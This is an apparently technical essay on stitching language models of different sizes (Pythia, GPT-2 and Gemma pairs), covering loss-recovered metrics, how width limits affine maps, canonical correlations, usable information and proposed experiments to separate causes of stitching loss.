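Loss recovered is useful when two hosts depend on their early layers to different degrees, because it scales each hybrid's excess loss by the gap between the host's own loss and its floor loss. However, the floor is so bad that poor hybrids get respectable scores. The Pythia down-stitch predicts worse than either of its parent models and still recovers 84% with the invented floor. A stricter alternative is to use the loss of the control stitch from a randomly initialised network as the floor. Whichever floor a researcher uses, the published table should include both floor losses so that others can recompute the score.

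### Percentages of loss

In the preprint's table, the stitched loss exceeds the host's native loss by 27%, 11% and 39% for the up-stitches and by 17%, 9.1% and 8.3% for the down-stitches. These figures are correct, but they are poor evidence about the asymmetry.

One problem with percentage increases in loss is that each direction is measured against a different native loss. If stitching raised the loss of both GPT-2 hosts by 0.30 nats, the up-stitch would be 10.8% worse and the down-stitch 9.8% worse, even though both hosts' probabilities had fallen by the same factor. The large model always has the smaller native loss in these pairs, so percentages always bias the comparison against the up-stitch.

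Dividing by the host's native loss distorts comparisons between model families more. Gemma's up-stitch has an excess only 8% larger than Pythia's (0.92 nats against 0.85), but its percentage excess is 44% larger, mostly because the Gemma host has a lower native loss.

Text is partly unpredictable, so every model's native loss includes an unknown amount that no model could remove. If the damage from stitching is given as a percentage of native loss, the same damage produces a smaller percentage on a test set with more of this irreducible loss. Dividing by the gap between the two models' native losses would be worse, because that gap can be tiny. The Gemma up-stitch is 0.76 nats worse than the small model, which would be a shortfall of 475% of the gap.

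Raising e to the excess loss gives the factor by which the stitch multiplies perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. For the GPT-2 pair, the factor is 1.36 up and 1.32 down.

### The small model's loss as a limit

Whichever measure is used, all six stitched losses are at or above the smaller model's native loss. Chen and colleagues make a stronger claim, that performance is "consistently bottlenecked by the worse (generally smaller) model". They attribute this to a difference in how the two models use their activation spaces, which prevents a linear stitch from recovering the large model's full performance.

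"Bottlenecked" is too strong a word for these results, because it suggests that the small model determines the hybrid's loss. The small model's loss looks like a limit that the six hybrids failed to pass, but only the GPT-2 up-stitch matches it. The other five are worse by between 0.21 and 0.76 nats, so something besides the small model's quality is making them worse.

The training objective may account for much of the limit on the down-stitch. The down map learns to reproduce the small model's own activations, so a perfect map would give exactly the small model's native loss, and errors will usually raise it. The objective does not reward supplying anything better than those activations, even when the large model's activations contain it.

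The up-stitch's training target does not impose this ceiling, because perfect reconstruction would give the large model's native loss. There is also no general reason why the up-stitch must do worse than the small model. The small model's remaining layers are one way to turn its activations into predictions, and the large model's later layers might have been a better one. The up-stitch's failure to beat the small model is therefore the more informative half of the pattern, though it rests on three hybrids.

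Evidence conflicts on whether a strong source can improve a weak host. *Understanding the Inner-Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (Brown, 2024) found that representations learnt with more data or a larger width can improve weaker language models through stitching, as Bansal and colleagues had found for image classifiers. In the three pairs of Chen and colleagues, the wider source never improved the narrower host. The training objective may explain the disagreement, since a map trained on the task itself may find inputs that serve the host better than its own. For Pythia and GPT-2, another possible reason is that both models of a pair learnt from the same text, so the larger one had no advantage in data. Both explanations are conjectures, but retraining the down map on next-token loss would test the first. A negative excess loss on held-out text would show that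 the limit came from the objective.

### Why Gemma stands apart

Gemma is the only pair in which the up-stitch has the higher raw loss. Its up-stitch is 0.76 nats worse than the 2B model alone, while its down-stitch is only 0.21 nats worse, the smallest excess of the six stitches. Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the Gemma experiment differs from the other two in several ways, so what follows is conjecture.

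The Gemma pair differs most visibly from the others in where it was cut. Chen and colleagues stitched the other pairs near the middle of the small model, but they stitched Gemma about three quarters of the way through both models, a depth they chose for uses such as steering. After the cut, the larger Pythia model still runs 8 of its 12 layers and GPT-2 medium runs 14 of its 24, while Gemma 2 9B runs only the last 9 of its 42.

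A late cut could favour the down-stitch. By that depth the 9B model has done most of the computation for predicting the next token, and its activations may already contain something close to a prediction that the 2B model's last six layers can read out. In the up-stitch, the 9B model has few layers left to improve on the 2B model's result or repair errors in the conversion. Lenc and Vedaldi also found that late layers of image networks are less interchangeable than early ones. But the small host also has few layers after a late cut and still did well, so depth alone does not explain why the errors hurt performance mainly in one direction.

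Poorly fitted maps are another possible explanation. Gemma's shorter texts left about 23 million activation pairs for training, a quarter of the number for the other families, and its maps have roughly ten times as many parameters as GPT-2's. That is still plenty of data for a linear regression, but gradient descent may not have converged in the steps available, and the inversion penalties may have favoured whichever model has the larger activations. Comparing each map with the exact regression solution would show whether gradient descent converged.

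The shorter texts could also have narrowed the native gap, since a 128-token limit hides any advantage the 9B model gets from long contexts. A smaller gap makes excess loss and raw loss more likely to rank the directions the same way, which is consistent with Gemma being the only pair where all the measures agree. The smaller gap does not explain why the up-stitch is so poor.

Each model family has results for only one cut depth, so the three pairs cannot separate the effect of family from the effect of depth. Stitching GPT-2 three quarters of the way through and Gemma at its middle would separate them, using the same code. If the up-stitch were also the worse one by raw loss at the late GPT-2 cut, the exception would be due to the depth of the cut and not to Gemma.

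## The limit set by the smaller model's width

Width is the easiest candidate explanation to examine, because part of its effect follows from linear algebra and can be known before anyone trains a map. Measuring the resulting loss takes an experiment, and Chen and colleagues ran one that comes close to doing so.

### Why the up-map reaches only a slice

Call the 768 entries of a GPT-2 small activation a₁ to a₇₆₈, and the rows of the matrix P↑ p₁ to p₇₆₈. The up-map's output is then

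h_A P↑ + b↑ = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a₇₆₈p₇₆₈ + b↑.

For every token of every text, the output is the same offset plus some mixture of the same 768 vectors. Such mixtures fill a flat slice with at most 768 dimensions. GPT-2 medium's space has 1,024, so there are at least 256 independent directions along which the output never changes, and the host receives the same constant there whatever the text. More data, a better optimiser or a different objective can tilt the slice, but none of them can add a dimension to it. (Chen and colleagues point to the same rank limit to explain, in part, why their transferred sparse autoencoders do worse in the large model.)

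The down-map has no such limit on its output, because 1,024 inputs are enough to reach every point of a 768-dimensional space. It does lose information about its input, because it maps two GPT-2 medium activations to the same vector if they differ only within a certain 256-dimensional subspace. This need not hurt the down-stitch, since its host's activations have only 768 dimensions.

The up-stitch confines activations to the slice only at the cut. From the next layer on, GPT-2 medium adds its own updates to the residual stream, and these can point in any direction, including the 256 that were constant at the cut. But it computes the updates from the activations it received, so it can't restore information that was only in those directions.

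### What the best affine map leaves over

The cost of a missing direction depends partly on how much the large model's activations normally vary along it. With the exact regression solution P↑ = C_AA⁻¹ C_AB, the errors of the up-map have the covariance

C_BB − C_BA C_AA⁻¹ C_AB.

The first term describes how the large model's activations vary, and the second is the part the map reproduces. Each diagonal entry of the difference is the variance in one entry of h_B that no affine function of h_A can predict. Swapping A and B gives the difference for the down-map, C_AA − C_AB C_BB⁻¹ C_BA.

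The second term has rank at most 768, because it passes through the small model's covariance matrix. So at least 256 independent weighted sums of GPT-2 medium's entries are uncorrelated with every entry of GPT-2 small's activation, and the leftover for these sums is their whole variance. This is true of any two models with these widths, however similar they are. In the other direction, there may be no such sums.

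The total variance that the up-map leaves unexplained is at least the variance of GPT-2 medium's activations along the 256 directions where they vary least. The up-map reaches this minimum only if the small model's activations perfectly predict the other 768 directions. If GPT-2 medium's activations barely vary along those 256 directions, the minimum is close to zero.

### The same correlations, divided by different widths

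Raw variance lets a few large directions dominate the score. One remedy is to whiten both sets of activations, which means rescaling and rotating them until every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. The covariance between the two whitened sets is

K = C_AA^(−1/2) C_AB C_BB^(−1/2).

The singular values of K are the canonical correlations, as *Two-Manifold Problems* (2011) explains. SVCCA averages these same correlations after its trimming. There are at most d_A of them, written ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. Swapping the two models transposes K, which does not change its singular values, so both directions of stitching have the same canonical correlations.

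They do not have the same errors. The best affine map explains ρ² of the variance along each matched direction and nothing along the unmatched ones. The unexplained share of whitened variance is therefore

up: 1 − (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …) / d_B

down: 1 − (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …) / d_A

The two maps have the same sum but different divisors. Even if every correlation were 1, the up-map would miss a fraction 1 − d_A/d_B of the large model's whitened variance, while the down-map would miss none of the small model's. A table of Pythia models on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists the widths of the Pythia pair as 512 and 768.

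| Pair | d_A | d_B | Least share the up-map misses | Least share the down-map misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 512 | 768 | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 768 | 1,024 | 25% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2,304 | 3,584 | 36% | 0% |

Real correlations are below 1, which narrows the difference. If the squared correlations in the GPT-2 pair averaged 0.8, the down-map would miss 20% of the variance and the up-map 40%. If they averaged 0.4, the maps would miss 60% and 70%. The asymmetry in reconstruction caused by width is therefore largest when the models otherwise match well.

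### Three factors, two of them shared

A small example shows how little we can infer about loss from these percentages. Suppose the large model's activation has three independent entries with mean zero and variances 4, 1 and 0.25, and the small model's activation holds only the first two.

The down-map drops the third entry and is exact. The best up-map copies the two entries it has and sets the third to its average, zero. It misses 0.25 of a total variance of 5.25, which is under 5%. Both canonical correlations are 1, so the up-map recovers two of the three whitened dimensions and misses a third of the whitened variance.

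Neither figure determines the loss. If the host's later layers do not use the third factor, the up-stitch does not increase the loss. But suppose the factor is either +0.5 or −0.5, equally often, and its sign alone decides which of two tokens comes next. The unmodified host can give the right token a probability close to 1. After the up-stitch, it can do no better than give each token a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats, although the map has reproduced more than 95% of the variance.

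### What the round trip costs

Chen and colleagues measured the loss directly. They mapped the large model's activations into the small model's space and back, then ran the rest of the large model on the result. The activations pass through only d_A dimensions, but all the information in them comes from the large model.

| Pair | Large model alone | After the round trip | Cost of the round trip | Up-stitch excess | Round trip as a share of the excess |
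|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.14 | 3.29 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 18% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 2.77 | 2.81 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 13% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.36 | 2.66 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 33% |

On this evidence, the narrow passage explains at most about 18%, 13% and 33% of the up-stitch's excess loss. The 13% for GPT-2 is the least precise, because rounding in the published losses alone could put it between 10% and 16%.

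The round trip and the up-stitch both end with the same up-map, so their outputs lie in the same slice and have the same constants in the missing directions. Loss rises by 0.04 nats when the slice holds GPT-2 medium's own information and by 0.31 nats when it holds GPT-2 small's. Most of the difference must come from the contents of the slice.

After the round trip, the larger Pythia model still beats the smaller one by 0.31 nats, about two thirds of the native gap, and GPT-2 medium still beats GPT-2 small by 0.26, nearly nine tenths of the gap. Most of the larger model's advantage can therefore survive being mapped into a space as narrow as the smaller model's. Gemma is again the exception. The 9B model scores 2.66 after the round trip, worse than the 2B model's 2.52. Gemma has the largest difference in width, and across the three pairs, the round trip worsens the larger model's score more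 where the share in the earlier table is higher. But three pairs that differ in more than width are too few to establish a trend, and poorly converged maps would also raise the Gemma figure, since the round trip uses both maps.

Mapping the small model's activations into the large model's space and back raises the loss by 0.02 nats for Pythia, 0.01 for Gemma and no measurable amount for GPT-2, under 1% in each case. This is a useful check that the maps trained properly. It is not evidence that the large model represents the same features, because activations can be mapped into a wider space and back without losing information, even when the map up is a random matrix.

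### Why these shares are upper bounds

The width limit is the lowest excess loss that any affine passage through d_A dimensions could reach. The large model's round trip is one such passage, so its excess loss can't be below the limit. It is probably higher, because Chen and colleagues trained the down-map largely to imitate the small model, whose dimensions may not be the ones that minimize the large model's excess loss.

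The toy example shows how this inflates the figure if the small model instead holds the first factor and a fourth one that the large model lacks. A down-map trained only to imitate the small model passes on the first factor and leaves the other entry at its average, since nothing in the large model predicts the fourth factor. After the activation is mapped back up, it has lost both the second factor and the third. Two dimensions are enough to carry the first and second factors, so only the loss of the third is due to width, but the round trip counts both losses as effects of width.

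The inversion penalties reduce this error because they are smaller when the down-map uses the idle entry to carry some of the large model's information. The round-trip error therefore depends on α, and could well be larger in a run at α = 0.

The shares also can't be subtracted from 100% to find the effect of other causes, because the losses from two faults need not add. Suppose the next token depends on two cues together, so that losing either one leaves the host guessing between two equally likely tokens. Frozen directions that remove one cue raise the loss by 0.69 nats, a small model that lacks the other also raises it by 0.69, and both faults at once still raise it by 0.69. The separate shares then sum to 200%. Or suppose either cue is enough alone. Each fault by itself then adds no loss, but the two together add 0.69. The round trip would show no effect of width, although a wider passage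 would have removed the up-stitch's added loss. The round trip bounds only the loss that the narrow passage causes on its own.

### A cleaner test without the small model

The width limit can be measured better without the small model. A researcher takes the large model's activations at the cut, keeps their components along the best d_A directions, replaces the rest with their average, and runs the rest of the large model from there. The result isn't affected by a second set of features, an imitation target or an inversion penalty.

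The best directions to keep depend on how errors are weighted. Principal component analysis keeps the directions with the most variance. It takes a few minutes to compute, but in the toy example it discards the third factor, which the host may need. Choosing the directions is an instance of reduced-rank regression, which looks for the best linear map of a limited rank. *A simple normative network approximates local non-Hebbian learning in the cortex* (2020) treats canonical correlation analysis and low-rank least squares as two special cases of it, and *Canonical Correlation Analysis as Reduced Rank Regression in High Dimensions* (2024) traces the link with canonical correlations back to Izenman in 1975. The two special cases weight errors along each direction differently. For stitching, the natural weight is an error's effect on the host's loss, so the most direct method is to train the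 projection on next-token loss.

Training on loss can also improve the host, as a self-stitch can, so the right comparison is with a full-width map trained in the same way. For GPT-2 medium, the effect of the width limit is the loss at rank 768 minus the loss at rank 1,024. Repeating the measurement at ranks from 256 upwards gives a curve and takes little extra compute. The up-map's rank can also be limited to 256, 384, 512 and so on. If its loss stops falling well before 768, more dimensions would probably not have helped the up-stitch.

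Taking a well-chosen slice may do little harm. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured how a small change to the residual stream at one layer alters its final state. In Llama 3.1 8B, whose width is 4,096, a change at the first layer affects the final state along only about seven directions, when each direction is weighted by how strongly it passes through. For a change at the last layer, the count is about 436. An untrained OLMo model showed no such narrowing, so training produces it.

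These counts describe sensitivity to small changes around particular inputs. The few directions that matter for one text may differ from those that matter for another, so over all texts a host may depend on far more than seven directions. Still, if the later layers respond strongly to only a small part of the space, losing a quarter of its dimensions could do no harm or severe harm, depending on which quarter is lost.

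### Superposition, and what width does during training

The small model's width may matter during training as well as at the cut, because the model had to learn its features in fewer dimensions. Models can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. GPT-2 small can therefore hold more features than its 768 dimensions, but its width affects how cleanly a linear map can read them.

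Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each independently on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise. The model stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A non-linear reader can treat f₁ as on when h is positive and f₂ as on when h is negative. This reader is wrong only when both features are on, and at p = 0.01 it explains 99% of each feature's variance. The best affine reader explains exactly half, however rare the features are.

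Suppose a small model stores the two features this way and a large model gives each its own axis. The down-map is exact because it only subtracts. The best affine up-map estimates the first feature as p + h/2. At p = 0.01, the large model receives 0.51 when only the first feature is on, 0.01 when both are off, and −0.49 when only the second is on. The first feature arrives at about half strength, and the second leaks into it with the opposite sign. The large model's round trip returns the same distorted values. This counts as a width loss, but a non-linear map could have avoided nearly all of it, so the width limit is a limit on affine maps.

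The same difference between linear and non-linear methods appears in larger systems. According to Shi and colleagues, a linear map that can read every combination of k active features needs a width that grows as k², apart from logarithmic factors, while sparse optimisation, a non-linear method, needs one that grows roughly as k. If the k² rule held exactly, a linear map could read only about 15% more simultaneous features from GPT-2 medium than from GPT-2 small, although GPT-2 medium is a third wider.

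To study how overlap between features affects loss, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a toy network to compress many sparse features into m dimensions and reconstruct them. They used weight decay to control how many features it represented. When it represented only the most frequent ones, how the loss fell with width depended on how common the omitted features were. When it represented all of them with overlaps, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because, when many directions share a space of m dimensions, their typical squared overlap is about 1/m. By this estimate, interference is a third higher in GPT-2 small than in GPT-2 medium.

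They then fitted the losses of four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^α, and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04. If we set the constant of proportionality from the native gap of 0.46 nats in the stitched Pythia pair, this rule predicts gaps of 0.24 for the GPT-2 pair and 0.13 for the Gemma pair. The measured gaps are 0.30 and 0.16. That is respectable agreement for a formula whose only variable is width, especially as the Gemma models come from outside the fitted families.

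The fit is weaker evidence about width than it seems, because larger models in a family are usually also deeper and have more parameters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers add to the loss, and suggest that this part may shrink at a similar rate to the part caused by limited width, in which case the fit could not separate the two. They also measured overlaps only in the output table, with tokens as the features, and not in the middle layers, where models are stitched.

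If they are right, GPT-2 small's narrow width could still cause much of the up-stitch's loss, by making the model's features noisier or leaving some of them out. The round trip can't detect this, since it never uses the small model's own activations. A test would need to stitch two models into the same host. Both would have the same depth and be trained on the same text, but one would have the small model's width and the other the large model's.

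## What the smaller model's activations lack, and what the host cannot use

Passing through a narrow space accounts for at most a third of the up-stitch's excess loss in the Gemma pair, and under a fifth in the other two pairs. Most of the rest must come from what the activations contain or how the host handles them. In the literal sense, the small model's activations almost certainly contain all the information the large model needs.

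### Each activation identifies the whole text

Both models start from the same tokens. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer's map from prompts to last-token vectors is injective with probability one, meaning that different prompts get different vectors. They assume a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, smooth activation functions, weights initialized at random from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps.

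The proof takes any two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning a convergent power series describes it near every point, so the distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because some weights separate the two prompts, such as those that make an attention head copy the first token at which they differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore give both prompts the same final vector with probability zero. Training keeps this probability at zero, because a gradient step does not map a region with volume to a region without any.

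The proof covers gradient descent with full or small batches, but developers usually train language models with Adam, so direct evidence is useful. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, at every layer of several models, including GPT-2 small, and found no collisions. They also recovered text from activations with an algorithm that works through the positions in order, trying candidate tokens at each one until the model produces a vector that matches the observed one. Given the vectors from one layer of GPT-2 small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without a mistake.

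GPT-2 small's activation determines the text, and the text determines everything GPT-2 medium computes. Some function must therefore turn GPT-2 small's activation into exactly the one GPT-2 medium would have produced. One way to compute it is to recover the prompt and run GPT-2 medium's first ten layers on it. A stitch that did this would have no excess loss, but it would contain the layers it was meant to replace.

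It therefore matters whether information is absent from an activation, meaning no function could recover it, or just not linearly readable, meaning some function could recover it but no affine map can. The injectivity result makes absence very unlikely for anything that depends on the text, but such information may still not be linearly readable. The theorem also covers transformers with random weights, so a vector can identify its prompt even when the network has computed nothing useful from it.

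The injectivity theorem also does not guarantee that the host's later layers will keep different stitched-in vectors distinct. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that language models are invertible only on actual text inputs; for arbitrary vectors, layers such as normalisation can map different inputs to the same output. A stitch usually gives the host vectors that no text would have produced there.

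### Usable information

To compare stitches, we need a measure of information that depends on the computation available to the reader. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide one. They fix a set V of allowed predictors, called the predictive family. Each predictor f takes an input x, or no input (written ∅), and assigns probabilities to the possible values of Y. Then

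H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −ln f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

H_V(Y | ∅) = the same, when the predictors receive no input

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The last quantity, usable information, is how much the input lowers the best achievable loss. The family V must include predictors that ignore their input, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every predictor, I_V equals Shannon mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, I_V equals the variance that a linear regression explains, up to a constant factor. Fitting a stitch by reconstruction therefore maximises usable information about the host's activations, while training it on next-token loss maximises usable information about the next token.

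For a stitch trained on loss, V consists of every affine map followed by the host's frozen later layers. X is the sequence of source activations up to the current position, and Y is the next token. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest loss that the stitched pair can reach, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest loss with a constant vector at every position. Their difference is the numerator of loss recovered, except that mean ablation uses the average vector, which may not be the best constant vector.

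Usable information, unlike mutual information, can differ by direction. Xu and colleagues give the example of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. For predictors with limited time, the input carries a lot of usable information about the output, but the output carries almost none about the input.

Computation can also create usable information. An encrypted message and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation can turn one into the other. But a reader who can't break the code learns about the plans only from the decrypted version, so decryption creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not contradict the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing cannot add mutual information, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use.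 Similarly, a language model's early layers make information easier for its later layers to use.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) connect this measure to stitching in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. The stitching penalty is the lowest excess loss that any allowed stitch can reach. They prove that this penalty, with negative values set to zero, equals the usable information that the host's own activations hold beyond what the source provides. Setting negative values to zero hides any case where a source improves its host, which is the most interesting possibility for a down-stitch.

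Almudévar and Ortega also compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers in both directions. Many pairs worked about equally well either way, but a substantial number did much better in one direction. They attribute this asymmetry to lost information, since no stitch can restore what a layer has discarded. This explanation does not fit language models if different texts always produce different activations. An unrestricted stitch could then let either model replace the other's early layers perfectly, so the asymmetry must come from the limits on the stitch and the host.

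### Two activations with the same text and the same width

For example, let a and b each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The small model's activation is (a, b) and the large model's is (a, ab). Both activations have two dimensions, and both determine a and b. The product ab determines which of two tokens comes next. The small model's later layers multiply the two entries to get ab, while the large model's later layers read it directly from the second entry. Both models have a native loss close to zero.

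| | Map trained on reconstruction | Map trained on next-token loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up-stitch excess | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| Down-stitch excess | 0.69 nats | 0 |

The up-stitch fails because every weighted sum of a and b is uncorrelated with ab. The best affine prediction of ab is therefore zero, and the host has to guess between two equally likely tokens. Training the stitch on the loss does not help, because the host's later layers read the second entry linearly. The host's own early layers multiply a by b, which creates 0.69 nats of usable information for an affine reader.

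How well the down-stitch works depends on how the map is trained. A map trained for reconstruction should output a and b, but b is uncorrelated with both a and ab, so the map outputs a and zero. The host multiplies them and gets zero, so its prediction is no better than a guess. A map trained on the loss instead outputs ab as the first entry and the constant 1 as the second. Their product is ab, so the host predicts perfectly from a vector unlike any it normally receives.

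The large model's activation is more useful for prediction, but it doesn't contain everything in the small model's activation. A down-stitch can therefore fail even when its source has completed more of the computation, and it may fail because the map has to reproduce an intermediate step that the source has already passed.

### What the down-stitch can separate

Two possible causes remain for the loss that width does not explain. The source may not have computed what the host's later layers read, or it may have computed it in activations that the host can't use because they differ from its own.

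In Chen and colleagues' down-stitches, the small host's loss is 0.21 to 0.61 nats above its native loss in every pair. If the only problem were that small models compute too little, this excess should be almost zero, because the source is the better model and the map has more than enough input dimensions. The reconstruction target explains why the down-stitch doesn't beat its host, but not why it does much worse.

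This shortfall gives a rough idea of how much performance is lost by joining two independently trained models. If that loss were the same for both hosts, subtracting it from the up-stitch's excess would leave 0.24 nats for Pythia, 0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.71 for Gemma. That would mean the small source's limitations, including its width, matter a lot for Gemma and hardly at all for GPT-2. But the two hosts may not be equally sensitive. The stitches between seeds described earlier would measure the loss for each host directly.

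Another, simpler possible reason for the shortfall is that the large model is a better source overall but not yet at the layer where Chen and colleagues cut it.

| Pair | Layers run before the cut, small model | Layers run before the cut, large model | Down-stitch excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 50% | 33% | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 50% | 42% | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 77% | 79% | 0.21 |

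The down-stitch does worse the further the large model's cut lags behind the small model's. The lag may not be the cause, since there are only three pairs and they differ in other ways, but this is easy to test by cutting the large model later.

The results from image networks look very different. Bansal and colleagues found that wider sources improved thinner hosts. Their wide and thin networks had the same number of layers, so the source had always completed the same share of its computation as the host. They also trained their stitches on the classification loss, which can make a source useful when training for reconstruction does not, as the example with a and b shows.

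Whether stitching works may also depend on the task. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations are interchangeable for a detailed task, they are also interchangeable for any coarser version of it. In their tests, stitched image networks almost always did at least as well when scored on 20 broad categories as on 100 specific ones. Sorting images into ten categories is a much coarser task than predicting one of 50,257 tokens, so success with images doesn't guarantee success with text.

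Bansal and colleagues saw no theoretical reason to expect a better network to work when stitched into a weaker host. The better network could have learnt complex features that the host's later layers can't decode. This did not happen in their experiments, but it could still happen in language models.

### Does a larger model compute new things?

If the large model does a different kind of computation from the small one, its activations should be hard to predict from the small model's. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* with Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, which share a tokenizer. For each pair of layers, they trained a linear map from the smaller model's activations to the larger model's, which took 80 GPU-days in total. They then measured the length of the error relative to the length of the true activation.

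The error was lowest between layers at about the same relative depth, such as the middle layers of both models. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model mostly spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps. They reasoned that if it used its extra layers for new work, the number of its layers that could be predicted would only be about the number of layers in the smaller model.

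This is good evidence that the two models go through similar stages, but weaker evidence that the larger one computes nothing new. A new feature that accounts for little of the activation's length would barely change the error, even if the model needed it to predict the next token. Transformer activations also tend to point in similar directions whatever the text, so a map can get a fairly low error by reproducing what they share. Csordás and colleagues never ran the 14B model's later layers on the mapped activations, so they have no loss to compare with the stitches. They tested only the small-to-large direction, and they acknowledge that one pair of models is limited evidence for their conclusion.

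Their result is compatible with an up-stitch that loses 0.3 nats or more. The small model may go through the same stages less precisely, so that an affine map recovers a noisy version of each feature, or it may lack a few features that matter more than their size suggests. The result is evidence against the idea that the large model's early layers do something entirely unlike anything the small model does.

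Another of their experiments is relevant to the Gemma up-stitch, where the 9B host runs only its last nine layers. They skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it worked on mathematical word problems. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the prediction for the current token but had little effect on predictions for later ones. They infer that the second half mainly refines a prediction from information already in the residual stream. If Gemma works similarly, this would support the earlier suggestion that the late cut leaves the 9B host little chance to make up for a weaker source. But they did not test Gemma, and in Qwen3 32B, unlike in their other models, the late layers contributed more than the early ones.

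### Tests that can tell the causes apart

Each test below changes one part of the stitched pair. All should use both stitching directions and the control stitches, because any added flexibility can lower the loss without revealing anything about the source.

| Change | If the excess loss falls | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Add a small non-linear part to the stitch | The source has the necessary ingredients, but not in linearly readable form | The missing step needs more computation, or information from other positions |
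| Take the source's activation from a later layer | The source does the missing work after the original cut | The source never does it in a linearly readable way |
| Combine several source layers | Another layer held something that the cut layer did not | None of those layers has it in linearly readable form |
| Use a larger source with the same host | The smaller source had not done enough | The host, or the mismatch between models, sets the limit |
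| Retrain the host's first layer after the stitch | The host could not use the form in which the information arrived | The missing work takes more than one layer |

A non-linear stitch would solve the example with a and b using two hidden units, because ab = |a + b| − 1. In a real model, if 64 hidden units remove most of the excess, the source was close to having what the host needs. If it takes thousands, the stitch is probably computing much of it itself, and comparing it with a stitch of the same size from a random network would help show how much.

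If a family of non-linear stitches includes every affine map, its best member can't be worse than the best affine map, so a higher loss points to a training problem. *BridgeKV* (2026) describes this problem in a related setting, where a small model continues a text from the attention keys and values that a large model has stored. Replacing the linear stitch with a two-layer network could hurt early training, because the network had to learn the alignment and the non-linear correction together. *BridgeKV* instead keeps the linear stitch and gradually adds the non-linear part through a learned scale. For residual streams, one can initialize the linear part with the exact regression solution and the scale at zero.

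Moving the source's cut takes less work because it needs only a new regression for each layer. The GPT-2 up-stitch could take activations from any of layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2 small, with the host still starting at layer 10 of GPT-2 medium. In the example, an activation taken after the small model has multiplied a and b would contain exactly what the host needs. The down-stitch should use later layers of GPT-2 medium, starting with the halfway point, layer 12. If its excess then drops sharply, the early cut caused much of the shortfall. Very late source layers are harder to interpret because they may already hold the small model's prediction and little else that the host can use.

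Combining source layers tests whether the small model had a useful feature and then removed it. This is plausible because Csordás and colleagues found that many layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B write updates that point against the existing residual stream, which suggests that they erase part of it. A researcher can concatenate the activations from layers 2, 4 and 6 of GPT-2 small into a 2,304-dimensional vector and fit an affine map from it to GPT-2 medium. This also removes the width limit, because the input is now wider than GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions. To separate the two effects, the researcher should limit the map's rank to 768 in one run and leave it free in another. Any improvement over a single-layer map in the limited run must come from the additional content.

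One could keep GPT-2 medium as the host and use GPT-2 small, a second copy of GPT-2 medium trained from another seed, GPT-2 large and GPT-2 XL as sources. If the quality of the source matters most, the excess should keep falling as the source grows. If similarity to the host matters most, the excess should be lowest for the second copy and rise again for the larger models. The same comparison is needed with a small host. *VERS* gives a hint of what to expect. It used affine maps to convert the activations of larger Qwen3 models for a network trained to explain the 1.7B model's activations in words. This worked only partly, and the explanations carried little that was specific to the larger model. That could be a limit of the network, but the maps were also fitted to imitate the small model's activations, which did not reward preserving anything else.

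Retraining the host's first layer is the most direct test of whether the host can use what it receives, but it is also the easiest to misread, because the layer may learn to do the computation the source lacks. A layer of GPT-2 medium has about 12.6 million weights, sixteen times as many as the stitch, and its attention module can move information between tokens. If retraining the layer helps but a non-linear stitch does not, the missing computation may involve other tokens. The same layer should also be retrained in the unmodified host and above a random source, to measure how much it improves without the trained source.

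The down direction, from the larger model into the smaller one, gives the clearest result. Suppose GPT-2 small reaches a lower loss when its layer 6 is retrained on GPT-2 medium's activations than when the same layer is retrained on GPT-2 small's own. GPT-2 medium's activations would then hold something useful that the original layer could not extract.

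## Finding the tokens and features behind the gap

A stitched pair could have the same average loss whether it loses a little on every token or a lot on a few. To find out what the small model's activations lack, a researcher also has to find which tokens the loss occurs on, and then which features are involved. Chen and colleagues report their stitched losses only as averages, and there seems to be no published token-by-token breakdown for any stitched pair of language models.

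### Loss token by token

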